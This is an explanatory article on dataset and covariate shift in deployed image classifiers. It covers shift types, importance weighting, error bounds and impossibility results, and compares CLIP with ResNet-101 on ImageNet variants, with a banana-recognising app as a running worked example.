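# Covariate and dataset shift in deployed image classifiers

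## Image classifiers, training data and the kinds of dataset shift

An image classifier is a program that takes in an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as banana, teapot or bus. Its developers train it on images labeled with their correct classes, and people then use it on images from elsewhere. Dataset shift is any difference between the images and labels used in training and those found in deployment. It usually lowers accuracy, sometimes slightly and sometimes so much that the classifier is no longer fit for its job.

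To the program, an image is a long row of numbers, normally three for each pixel. A formula with many adjustable numbers, the parameters, turns that row into one score per class. In most classifiers the scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the program reports the class with the highest. Training means adjusting the parameters. For each labelled image the developers compute a loss, a number for how bad the answer was; a common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the score for the correct class. A banana photograph that gets 0.9 for "banana" costs about 0.1, and one that gets 0.1 costs about 2.3. An optimisation procedure then changes the parameters in a great many small steps to push down the average loss,

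(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)],

where x₁ to xₙ are the training images, y₁ to yₙ their labels, f the classifier and ℓ the loss. What the developers really want, as the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains, is a low average over the whole population of images. Nobody has the whole population, so the training images stand in for it. The formula has no term for any other image.

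### What a held-out test set predicts

A low loss on the training images doesn't show that a classifier will do well on new ones, because a flexible enough model can fit each training image individually. Developers therefore set some labelled images aside before training and afterwards measure the share that the classifier gets right. Accuracy on this held-out test set predicts later accuracy very accurately, provided that the later images come from the same source. If the classifier gets 90% of 10,000 held-out images right, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points, so its accuracy on another large batch from that source will almost certainly be close to 90%.

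But those 0.3 points cover only random variation in which images were sampled, not the effect of a change of source, and a bigger test set from the old source would not help measure that effect. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had covered every roadside with one simple texture and the detector had come to depend on it. The account gives no company name or figures, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show how often this happens. Saenko argues more generally in *Is My Dataset Biased?* that no finite dataset can include all the variation in the world, and that the habit of measuring progress on images like the training images hides the danger of failure elsewhere.

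Training data comes from a particular time as well as a particular place. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, warn that a model can do well on held-out data from the same period as its training data and still fail on later data. Even a deliberate attempt to recreate a dataset can produce different data, as happened with ImageNet, the best-known dataset in the field. ImageNet is a large set of labelled images, mostly photographs, that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers. Its usual version has 1,000 classes, taken from a larger set of about 21,000 built on WordNet, a hierarchy of English word meanings (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023, *ImageNet-OOD*). *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports accuracy drops of 11% to 14% on a newly built ImageNet test set and attributes them to slightly harder images.

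### Covariate, label and concept shift

"Source" needs a more exact counterpart. A distribution gives how often each kind of image, with its label, turns up in a given source. Take an invented example: an app that names the object in any picture a user uploads, and whose developers trained it mostly on photographs. Suppose that bananas make up 2% of the training images and that 5% of the banana pictures are drawings. Drawn bananas are then 0.02 × 0.05, or one in a thousand, of the whole collection. The joint probability p(x, y) assigns a share of this kind to every pairing of an image x with a label y, and dataset shift means that the joint probability in training differs from the one in use:

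p_train(x, y) ≠ p_use(x, y).

*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), a book that grew out of a 2006 conference workshop, named and defined dataset shift. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) credits it with the first use of the term. The book points out that textbook methods assume the training and test distributions are identical. In the opening chapter, Amos Storkey describes a camera company that has developed pattern-recognition software for its own cameras and now wants to sell it for others, and asks whether the company needs to worry about the differences between cameras.

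A joint probability splits into two factors, and there are two ways to split it:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y).

Here p(x) is how common an image is, p(y | x) is the probability of a label given the image, p(y) is how common a class is, and p(x | y) is how common an image is within its class. The main kinds of dataset shift differ in which of these factors changes.

Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same ("covariate" is the statistician's word for an input). For example, users of an upload app may start sending more drawings of bananas. The correct label for each drawing is still "banana", but the mix of images has changed. If the classifier gets 95% of banana photographs and 50% of banana drawings right, and drawings are 5% of banana pictures, its accuracy on bananas is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.50, or about 93%. If drawings rise to 40%, accuracy falls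 to 77%, even though the parameters and the difficulty of each picture are the same. A shift toward photographs would raise accuracy instead. A well-known comparison of two classifiers on bananas in several styles concerns this kind of shift. The theory of how to correct for it is based on importance weights, the ratios of p_use(x) to p_train(x).

Label shift is a change in p(y) while p(x | y) stays the same. For example, bananas might become a larger share of uploads because of a popular recipe, while pictures of bananas look the same as before. This changes the right answer for unclear photographs but not for clear ones. Suppose a blurred yellow crescent appears equally often among pictures of bananas and pictures of yellow squash. If the two classes are equally common, the probability that it shows a banana is one half. If bananas become five times as common as squash, the probability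 rises to five in six, and a classifier that still splits its score evenly underestimates it.

Covariate shift and label shift can overlap. If every image has one unambiguous label, a rise in the share of banana images changes p(x) but not p(y | x), so it meets both definitions, as *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes.

Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), the correct label for the same image. For example, the operator of the app might decide that plantains no longer count as bananas and belong under "other fruit", an existing class. If one upload in 500 shows a plantain and the classifier has been calling all of them bananas, accuracy drops by 0.2 percentage points on the day of the decision, even though the images have not changed. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme case in which all cats become "dogs" and all dogs become "cats" while the images stay the same,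 so no one could detect the change from the images alone.

### Inconsistent names

Papers define these terms differently, so readers have to check the definitions each time. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found "covariate shift" used both for changes that leave p(y | x) the same and for changes in p(y | x) itself. They proposed defining the terms by causal direction. They use covariate shift only where the input determines the label, and label shift, which they call "prior probability shift", only where the label determines the input, as a disease determines its symptoms.

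That rule is awkward to apply to pictures. A person who labels an upload looks at the image and picks a name, so the image determines the label, but the image was itself produced by an object, such as a banana on a table. If the object is treated as the cause, the wave of banana drawings has to be classed as concept shift, because for problems of that type Moreno-Torres and colleagues define concept shift as a change in p(x | y) with p(y) fixed. Sorting shifts only by which factor changes, without the causal condition, avoids this, but covariate and label shift then overlap.

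Usage still varies. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution over time, and separates "real" drift, a change in p(y | x), from "virtual" drift, a change in p(x). *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, treats "concept drift" as another name for concept shift and uses "distribution shift" for any difference between training and test data. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) uses "distributional shift" only for a change in p(y | x).

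Papers are also inconsistent about label shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the usual formula but illustrates it with the arrival of a new class. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) holds p(y | x) fixed, whereas most authors hold p(x | y) fixed. If p(y | x) is fixed, the class shares can change only when the mix of images changes, so this definition describes a special case of covariate shift.

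### How drift enters

Some dataset shift is already present when a classifier is deployed. For example, developers often train on equal numbers of images per class, such as 1,000 for each of 1,000 classes, but the photographs people take are spread very unevenly across classes. Drift is dataset shift that arises after deployment.

Fashion gradually changes the upload app's pictures, as running shoes get thicker soles and kettles change shape. Gama and colleagues call this incremental drift and compare it to a sensor that slowly wears out. Traffic cameras are a literal example, because weather and dirt degrade their lenses.

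When a manufacturer replaces one kettle with another, households often switch over several years. During that time, pictures of both designs arrive, with the new one making up a growing share. Specialists use the term "gradual drift" only for this kind of overlap. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines a drift by its start and end times, between which the joint distribution changes. The end comes later than the start in gradual and incremental drift, while the two coincide in abrupt drift.

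A software update can cause abrupt drift. If the app's developers change how it compresses pictures before the classifier receives them, every later upload looks slightly different, even though users photograph the same things. A new camera similarly changes its owner's pictures. Storkey, in the book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, calls this domain shift. He describes it with a hidden variable x₀, the scene, which stays the same while the function F that produces the recorded image x = F(x₀) changes. Changes in lighting also fit this description.

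Data distributions can recur with the seasons. Snow, heavy coats and decorated trees are common in images uploaded in December and gone by spring. *CaDrift* (2026) gives the change of seasons as the most intuitive example of recurrent drift. The harm depends on when the developers collected their images. A collection made between May and August has hardly any snow, while one made over a full year has plenty. However, the full-year collection's test score is an average over twelve months and may hide a low score in January.

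New users can change everything at once. Storkey treats data as a mixture of sources, each with its own characteristics, whose proportions vary:

p(x, y) = p(source 1) p(x, y | source 1) + p(source 2) p(x, y | source 2) + …

Suppose 2% of existing users' uploads are drawings. A group of primary schools then adopts the app, and 60% of their pupils' uploads are drawings. When the schools account for a quarter of all uploads, the overall share of drawings is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 60%, or 16.5%. Pupils may also upload more fruit and fewer car parts, which is label shift. If the schools are in a region where people call plantains bananas, the correct label for the same picture depends on who sent it, so the overall p(y | x) changes too. Names for soft drinks also vary by region in the United States.

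Researchers disagree somewhat about how common such mixtures are. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases in which both factors change because they consider them rarer than the others and too hard to solve. Holzinger and Colletti hold that the kinds of shift rarely occur in isolation, and Gama and colleagues also expect combinations. None of them counts how often mixtures occur. The mixed view is still more plausible for a system like the upload app, because there is no reason to expect a new group of users or a new product to affect only one factor.

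### Classes absent from training

So far every picture has had a correct answer on the classifier's list. A drawn banana looks different from the bananas the classifier knows, but a better classifier with the same list could get it right. If an app's list has no entry that covers jackfruit, the app will return a wrong name for a picture of one. The scores still add up to 1 and one class still has the highest score, possibly a high one. Retraining on more pictures of the existing classes cannot fix this. The operator has to add an entry to the list or give the app a way to decline to answer.

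Yang and colleagues call the arrival of classes absent from training semantic shift, and contrast it with covariate shift, which involves only the training classes. They tried to collect images of classes clearly outside ImageNet's 1,000, but the boundary was hard to draw. An earlier dataset had used "pastry dough" as a new class although ImageNet already has "dough". Violas and violins are nearly impossible to tell apart in a photograph unless they lie side by side. The class list can also be ambiguous. If a classifier is trained to separate dogs from vehicles, a cat could be a new class, or it could be an unfamiliar kind of animal if the classes are understood as animals and vehicles. After automatic filtering, the team spent 20 hours selecting by hand 637 classes that were clearly distinct from ImageNet's.

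## What probability theory says about a classifier under shift

Much of what covariate shift does to accuracy is plain arithmetic. Suppose that the upload app's training images are 98% photographs and 2% drawings, while the pictures its users send are 70% photographs and 30% drawings. The classifier gets 90% of photographs and 40% of drawings right, whichever source they come from. On held-out images from the training source, its accuracy is

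0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.89,

and on the live images it is

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.75.

The model is unchanged, but its accuracy has fallen by 14 percentage points. The held-out score of 89% was correct for the training mix, but it hardly depended on drawings, since the model would still have scored 88% if it had misclassified every drawing.

### Importance weights

The developers can work out the 75% without labelling any live images, provided that they know how the mix has changed and that the correct labels have not. Write e(x) for the probability that the classifier's answer to image x is wrong. Under covariate shift p(y | x) is the same in training and in use, and therefore so is e(x). The live error is the average of e(x) over live images. Multiplying and dividing by p_train(x) turns this into an average over training images:

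live error = Σ p_use(x) e(x) = Σ p_train(x) × [p_use(x) / p_train(x)] × e(x).

The ratio in square brackets is the importance weight w(x). In the app, every photograph has a weight of 0.70/0.98, or 0.714, and every drawing has a weight of 0.30/0.02, or 15. In a held-out set of 10,000 training-source images, the classifier gets 980 of the 9,800 photographs and 120 of the 200 drawings wrong. The unweighted error is therefore 1,100/10,000, or 11%. Weighting each mistake gives (980 × 0.714 + 120 × 15)/10,000, or 25%, which is the live error. Each image's term in the training loss can also be multiplied by its weight, which makes the average an unbiased estimate of the live loss.

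The weighted estimate of live accuracy depends mainly on 200 drawings that each count 15 times, so it is much noisier than an estimate from 10,000 live images would be. A common measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size. For weights that average 1, it equals the number of labelled images divided by the mean squared weight. Here the mean squared weight is 0.98 × 0.714² + 0.02 × 15² = 0.5 + 4.5 = 5, so the 10,000 images provide roughly as much information as 2,000 live ones. Even this overstates the precision for this classifier, because its mistakes are concentrated among the heavily weighted drawings. The weighted error has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for 2,000 labelled live images and 0.4 for 10,000. Measuring accuracy on photographs and drawings separately, then combining the two in live proportions, reduces the standard error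 to 1.1 points.

Nobody knows p_train(x) or p_use(x) for real images. Developers could estimate each from samples and divide, but Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) warn in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* that this tends to work poorly for data with many dimensions, and a typical image has many thousands. Their method estimates the ratio w(x) directly from unlabelled samples. It models w(x) as a sum of bumps centred on live samples and adjusts their heights to bring w(x) p_train(x) as close as possible to p_use(x), while keeping the average weight over the training samples at 1.

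Differences between training and live images reduce the effective sample size even when they have nothing to do with the label. Suppose a phone maker's watermark appears on 10% of training images and 50% of live ones, equally often on photographs and drawings and in every class. Weights computed from the full image have to correct for the watermark too, which raises the mean squared weight from 5 to 13.9 and reduces the effective sample size from 2,000 to 720. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes computing the weights from a learned representation, a shorter list of numbers that a network extracts from each input. The error bounds for neural networks then improve with sample size at a rate that depends on the length of this list, not the size of the raw input. However, the representation has to keep everything relevant to the label, and the bounds include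 a penalty for whatever it loses.

### Images that the training source cannot produce

The support of a distribution is the set of images it can produce. Because the weighting identity divides by p_train(x), it fails for any live image outside the training support. If the app's developers had trained on photographs alone, the weight of a drawing would be 0.30/0, which is undefined, and a weighted average over the photographs would leave out the 30% of live pictures that are drawings. Calculations on the photographs could show only that live accuracy is between 63%, if the classifier gets every drawing wrong, and 93%, if it gets every drawing right.

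Where the supports do overlap, the largest weight limits how high the live error can be. No kind of picture in the original example is more than 15 times as common in use as in training, so the live error is at most 15 times the training-source error. If a classifier is wrong on 0.1% of held-out images, this gives a useful limit of 1.5%. An error of 11% gives a limit of 165%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

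*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proves a more refined guarantee of this type. It requires only that any event with substantial probability in live data also had non-negligible probability in training. The paper acknowledges that this excludes most cases of practical interest, in which some live inputs may never have occurred in training. It therefore splits each input into features and considers training and live data that overlap on some features and differ arbitrarily on others. In a drawing of a banana, for example, the outline might match the training data while the colour and texture differ.

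Missing support also makes concept shift hard to measure. Measuring a change in p(y | x) requires a value of p_train(y | x), which does not exist for an image that the training source cannot produce. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing measure is ill-defined for this reason, which makes the error bounds built on it loose and impossible to estimate. The paper replaces it with a measure that can be estimated from samples. *Contextures* (2025) is a theory of how large models learn representations, and its chapter on shift covers only cases where the live support lies inside the training support. Even with that restriction, its main conclusion is that generalising to a new distribution is extremely hard, in theory and in practice.

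It is hard to tell whether two collections of real images overlap, because practically no photograph occurs in both, pixel for pixel. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) point out that when possible inputs far outnumber samples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples. Any labels are then consistent with covariate shift. Weighting works for the app only because somebody has divided the images into "photograph" and "drawing" and assumed that the classifier's accuracy within each group stays the same. If live drawings are sketchier than the 200 in the held-out set, the answer of 25% is wrong.

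### Why accuracy falls when the correct labels stay the same

A classifier may be unsafe even when the correct labels do not change, because it learns to label photographs much better than drawings. This difference needs an explanation.

One possible reason is that the model cannot represent the right rule. Suppose its parameters allow only two rules. Rule A gets 90% of photographs and 40% of drawings right, and rule B gets 82% and 80%. On the training mix, rule A is 89% accurate and rule B is 82% accurate, so ordinary training selects rule A. On the live mix, rule A is 75% accurate and rule B is 81% accurate, so training with importance weights would select rule B. If the model can also represent rule C, which gets 90% of photographs and 80% of drawings right, training selects rule C with or without weights because it is the most accurate of the three on both mixes.

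Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proved a general result of this kind for maximum likelihood, which for a classifier means minimising the average logarithmic loss. A model is well specified if some setting of its parameters gives the true p(y | x), and misspecified otherwise. As the sample grows without limit, unweighted training is optimal for a well-specified model, while weighting each example's loss by p_use(x)/p_train(x) is optimal for a misspecified one. For moderate sample sizes, the best weighting lies between the two, and Shimodaira selects it with a criterion that estimates the expected loss.

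So a sufficiently flexible model with enough data needs no reweighting. "Enough" can be a great deal, however. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended the result to finite samples. They proved that for a well-specified model no method improves on unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor, its excess loss on live data, meaning the loss beyond that of the true rule, is at most

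Tr(I_use × I_train⁻¹) / n.

I_train and I_use are Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely an average image from each source determines each parameter, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. As a simplification, suppose one parameter governs photographs, another governs drawings, and every image is equally informative about its own parameter. The trace is then 0.70/0.98 + 0.30/0.02, or 15.7, compared with 2 without a shift. The excess loss is about eight times as large because there are so few drawings to learn from, and weighting does not add more drawings.

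Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are flexible enough to count as "approximately" well specified. Sugiyama and colleagues had already replied to an earlier version of this argument. A very flexible model has high variance, which means that the result depends heavily on which images were in the training set, so in practice developers want a moderately complex model. They usually choose it by its accuracy on held-out images, but under covariate shift that accuracy is misleading unless it is weighted. In the example above, developers using unweighted accuracy would choose rule A over rule B.

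The theorem of Ge and colleagues assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, but a deep network with more parameters than training images can usually fit those images perfectly in many ways, and the resulting classifiers may disagree about other images. Suppose that every banana in the training photographs is yellow and nothing else yellow is curved. A classifier could recognise bananas by their full shape or by a curved patch of yellow, with the same training loss. The shape rule would label a pencil drawing of a banana correctly, but the colour rule would probably mislabel it. The curved yellow patch is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training images but not in general. The model is well specified here, but more training photographs of the same kind would not help, because the two rules agree on all of them.

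Theory for models of this size mostly covers simpler cases. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies linear regression with more parameters than training samples. The training data vary strongly along a few major directions and weakly along many minor ones. The fitted model absorbs random noise along the minor directions, which does little harm if new data vary little along them. If the total variation of new data along the minor directions is no greater than in training, and the shift along the major directions is also limited, the error falls about as quickly with sample size as it would without a shift. If new data vary much more along the minor directions, the noise affects the predictions. In some of these cases, the error falls no faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of training samples, so a hundred times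 as much data reduces it only tenfold. Discarding the minor directions before fitting achieves a rate of 1/n, a hundredfold reduction for the same increase in data, provided that the true signal lies mainly along the major directions.

These theorems are about linear models and squared error, so they suggest a mechanism for image classifiers but do not establish it. The mechanism fits the drawing example. Line thickness and paper grain barely vary among photographs, so a model can respond to them arbitrarily without affecting its held-out score.

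Reweighting may also lose its effect in overparameterised models. Tang and colleagues cite earlier proofs that weighted and unweighted training of overparameterised linear models converge to the same solution. Once a model fits every training image exactly, its loss is zero, and multiplying it by any weight still gives zero. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) notes a similar weakness in large networks trained on classes of unequal size.

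Even the best possible classifier can lose accuracy if live images are more ambiguous than the training images. Suppose that 5% of training images are blurred crescents, each equally likely to be a banana or a squash, and the rest are clear. The best possible classifier gets every clear image and half of the blurred ones right, for an accuracy of 97.5%. If blurred crescents rise to 30% of live images, its accuracy falls to 85%. No amount of training would recover the difference, although a sharper camera might.

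### A bound on the live error

The best-known attempt to limit the damage in general is a theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to classifiers with two classes, such as "banana" and "not banana", and does not assume that p(y | x) stays the same. Let H be a family of classifiers, for example all those that one network can represent with different parameters. Given m unlabelled images from each source, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every classifier h in the family:

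err_use(h) ≤ err_train(h) + ½D + 4√[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m] + λ.

err_train(h) is the error on the training source, which a held-out test set can estimate.

D measures the difference between the two sources that classifiers in the family can detect. For any two of these classifiers, the images on which they disagree make up some share of the training sample and some share of the live sample. D is twice the largest gap between those shares over all pairs, so ½D runs from 0 to 1. An earlier theorem in the same paper uses the largest gap over all sets of images, not only those on which two classifiers disagree, but this makes the bound larger, and finite samples cannot give an accurate estimate of that gap.

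The square root term allows for sampling error in D. The number v is the VC dimension of the family, which is the size of the largest set of images that the family can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the family is.

λ is the sum of the errors on the two sources for the classifier in H that makes this sum smallest. It is large if the family is too simple or if the correct labels have changed. Calculating it takes labelled live images.

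The proof compares h with that best joint classifier, h*. The live error of h is at most the live error of h* plus the share of live images on which the two disagree. By the definition of D, that share exceeds the corresponding share of training images by at most ½D. The two can disagree on a training image only if at least one of them is wrong about it, so the training share is at most the sum of their training errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of the training and live errors of h*.

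For the app, the bound is far too pessimistic. This calculation treats the app's 11% error as that of a two-class classifier and assumes that rule C is the best joint classifier. λ is then the sum of rule C's errors, 10.2% on the training mix and 13% on the live mix, or 23.2%. If the family contains a pair of classifiers that disagree on exactly the drawings, and no pair with a larger gap, ½D is 0.30 − 0.02, or 28%. Even with unlimited samples, the bound is 11 + 28 + 23.2, or about 62%, while the true live error is 25%. With a million images from each source and δ = 0.05, the sampling term adds another 68 points for a linear classifier with a VC dimension of only 1,000. Deep image classifiers have much higher VC dimensions, which make this term larger.

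In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) explain why such bounds are usually vacuous in practice. D reaches its maximum whenever some pair of classifiers separates the two sources perfectly, even by a harmless difference such as a border that a new version of the app puts around every picture. The bound also has to hold for every classifier in the family, although the developers care about only one, and it allows for the worst possible live labels. Rosenfeld and Garg note that if real labels were that bad, accuracy under shift would be exactly 0%.

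Their alternative looks for a simple rival classifier that agrees with the developers' classifier on training images and disagrees with it as much as possible on live ones. The resulting bound on live error holds if the true error rises no more from training to live images than disagreement with the rival does. They tested it on 11 vision datasets. Excluding training methods designed to make training and live images hard to tell apart, a version that uses only the classifier's output scores held in 99% of cases and differed from the true error by 15 percentage points on average. Four methods that estimate accuracy without a guarantee were closer, at 7 to 11 points, but underestimated the error in 70% to 88% of cases. The "almost" in the title matters because, apart from sampling error, the condition on the rival is equivalent to the bound itself, so evidence that it held on past shifts does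 not prove it will hold on the next one.

The divergence can still be useful for comparing shifts. To estimate it, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues suggest training a classifier to distinguish training samples from live ones. The fewer errors it makes, the larger the estimated divergence. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applied a version of this method to the internal activations of image models that predict human-named concepts as an intermediate step. Across the shifts it examined, the correlation between estimated divergence and actual error was above 0.9. This suggests that the divergence may help rank similar shifts by severity, but using it to estimate accuracy would still require labelled shifts for calibration.

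### Two worlds with the same data

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that no method can do without such assumptions, however many unlabelled live images it has. In a version of their argument for the app, the training images are all photographs and the live images are all simple outlines of a crescent. The users who send these outlines mean bananas in the banana world and moons in the moon world. The labelled training images and the unlabelled live images are the same in both worlds. Covariate shift holds in both, since no image has one correct label in training and another in use.

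Any method receives the same data in both worlds, so it must return the same classifier. If that classifier can only choose between "banana" and "not banana", every label it gives an outline is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its error rates in deployment therefore add up to 100% across the two worlds, and at least one of them is 50% or more, regardless of sample size.

A classifier can fail on live inputs even when they look similar to the training inputs. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues place training inputs at the odd multiples of a tiny step along a line and live inputs at the even multiples. All the training inputs belong to class 0 and all the live inputs to class 1. For classifiers that cut the line at a single threshold, the divergence is close to zero, because no interval holds a noticeably larger share of one source than of the other. Yet the best classifier for the training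 inputs is wrong on nearly all the live ones. The 2010 bound allows for this failure because its λ term is close to 1 here. By that bound, a small divergence and a small λ are together enough to keep the live error from being much higher than the training error. Neither is enough alone, even under covariate shift.

Reweighting can backfire for the same reason. In another of their examples, training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct class is 1 except between, say, 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. Live inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The classifier must answer 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Unweighted training puts the threshold at 0.7, which gets 10% of the training inputs wrong, so the classifier answers 0 for every live input. Weighted training counts only the inputs above 0.9, where the training labels are 1, so the classifier answers 1 for every live input.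 Weighting therefore cuts the live error from 100% to almost nothing if the live labels are also 1, but raises it from almost nothing to 100% if they are 0. In this simple version the second case involves concept shift, but interleaving the training and live inputs as before makes it consistent with covariate shift.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) states that, even with perfect knowledge of the training distribution and p_use(x), one can determine an arbitrary classifier's live accuracy only if an assumption about the shift fixes p_use(y | x). Assuming either covariate shift with overlapping support or label shift is enough, but the two assumptions give different answers from the same data.

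Suppose that bananas and squash are equally common in training, and that 90% of banana pictures and 30% of squash pictures show something curved. A classifier that calls everything curved a banana and everything else a squash is right 80% of the time. Curved objects make up 60% of the training images but 84% of the images uploaded after deployment. If this is label shift, bananas now make up 90% of uploads, and accuracy has risen to 88%. If it is covariate shift, a curved object is as likely to be a banana as before, and accuracy has fallen to 77%. The unlabelled images are identical in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether the classifier has become more or less accurate.

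*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning with a chapter on shift, says that such results are meant to make the assumptions explicit and do not promise "distribution-free extrapolation". Instead of relying on an assumption, the app's developers can label some live images. If they label 400 randomly chosen uploads, they can estimate the 75% accuracy with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, whatever kind of shift has occurred.

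## The same classifiers compared across datasets, with bananas as the example

Rules A and C in the invented app are equally accurate on photographs but differ widely on drawings, and two real classifiers show a similar pattern. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared ResNet-101, a standard ImageNet classifier, with CLIP, a model they had built at OpenAI. Both classify 76.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly, but CLIP leads by 6 to 74 percentage points on five other datasets. The researchers illustrated each dataset with pictures of bananas, a class that all the datasets include.

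### CLIP and ResNet-101

ResNet-101 learned from ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images, while CLIP learned from 400 million images collected from the internet, each with its accompanying text. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. During training, the developers fed it batches of N image–text pairs. They adjusted both networks to raise the cosine similarity of the two lists (the cosine of the angle between them, treated as vectors) for the N true pairs and lower it for the N² − N false ones. OpenAI's *CLIP*, a short introduction to the model, gives 32,768 as the number of texts that compete for each image, which makes about a billion false pairs per batch.

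To use CLIP as a classifier, a user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a banana" for each class, and the text network turns each phrase into a vector. The classifier assigns a new image to the class whose vector is most similar to the image's own. It is called zero-shot because it needs the class names but no labelled images from the task. However, Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they repeatedly checked accuracy on full validation sets, often with thousands of labelled examples, while developing CLIP, so the development process was not strictly zero-shot.

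| Dataset | ResNet-101 (%) | CLIP (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | 51.2 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | 39.7 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | 74.4 |

The figure gives accuracy over whole datasets, and either model could do much better or worse on bananas than on the average class. The datasets also cover different sets of classes. ImageNet-R has 200 classes and ImageNet has 1,000, so CLIP's higher score on ImageNet-R (88.9%, against 76.2% on ImageNet) doesn't mean that paintings are easier for CLIP to classify than photographs. For their summary, Radford and colleagues therefore compared each dataset with only the matching ImageNet classes, and they added two datasets made from video frames. In that comparison, ResNet-101 makes five times as many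 mistakes on the seven shifted datasets as on ImageNet, and CLIP models close up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted datasets.

The two models differ in training images, in the kind of label, and in architecture, so the table can't show which difference matters. CLIP's training images came from the internet and might have included the test images. Radford and colleagues searched them for near-copies of images from 35 test datasets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed a dataset's overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points; the largest estimated gain was 0.6. They could not confirm that their search found every copy among 400 million images, but copies would have to be far more common than this to explain gaps of 35 points or more.

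Drawings may not count as a shift for CLIP at all, since its training collection of 400 million internet images presumably contains plenty of them. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP does little to fix the brittleness of deep learning and instead relies on training data so varied that almost any test image will resemble something in it. Handwritten digits are an exception. The training data contained almost nothing like the digits of MNIST, an old and easy dataset, and CLIP got only 88% of them right, fewer than a simple linear method applied to the raw pixels.

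### How the datasets were made

ImageNet's makers collected candidate images by querying search engines with each class's synonyms, according to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020). They then hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a class definition above a grid of candidate images and selected those that contained such an object. An image entered the dataset only if a convincing majority of workers selected it. The number of votes depended on the class. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) mentions that a good consensus might require five workers for a Burmese cat but far fewer for a cat.

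ImageNetV2 is an attempt to repeat this procedure, while the other datasets depart from it on purpose. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes them. ImageNet-R holds 30,000 renditions, such as paintings, embroidery and toys, of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet Sketch holds 50,000 black-and-white sketches covering all 1,000 classes. ObjectNet holds about 50,000 photographs of real objects in unusual poses, with varied camera angles and backgrounds. Only 113 of its 313 classes overlap with ImageNet and can be used to test an ImageNet classifier. Even for these, the class names matter slightly, since CLIP gained 2.3 points on ObjectNet when Radford and colleagues gave it ObjectNet's names instead of ImageNet's.

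Results on ImageNet-A need more caution than the rest because the dataset contains only images that a ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-101, got wrong. Its 7,500 natural images, from 200 classes, come from a large number of labelled images downloaded from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites. ResNet-50 would score zero on them however ordinary they were. It would also score zero on the roughly 24% of ImageNet test images that it misclassifies, with no change of style, setting or source.

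ResNet-101's 2.7% is therefore largely a result of how the images were selected. CLIP took no part in choosing them, so its 77.1% isn't lowered in the same way. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect of this selection by plotting ImageNet-A accuracy against ImageNet accuracy for many models. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, and accuracy rises steeply above that point. The largest difference in the table is thus the least reliable measure of how much accuracy falls when the images change.

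### A second ImageNet

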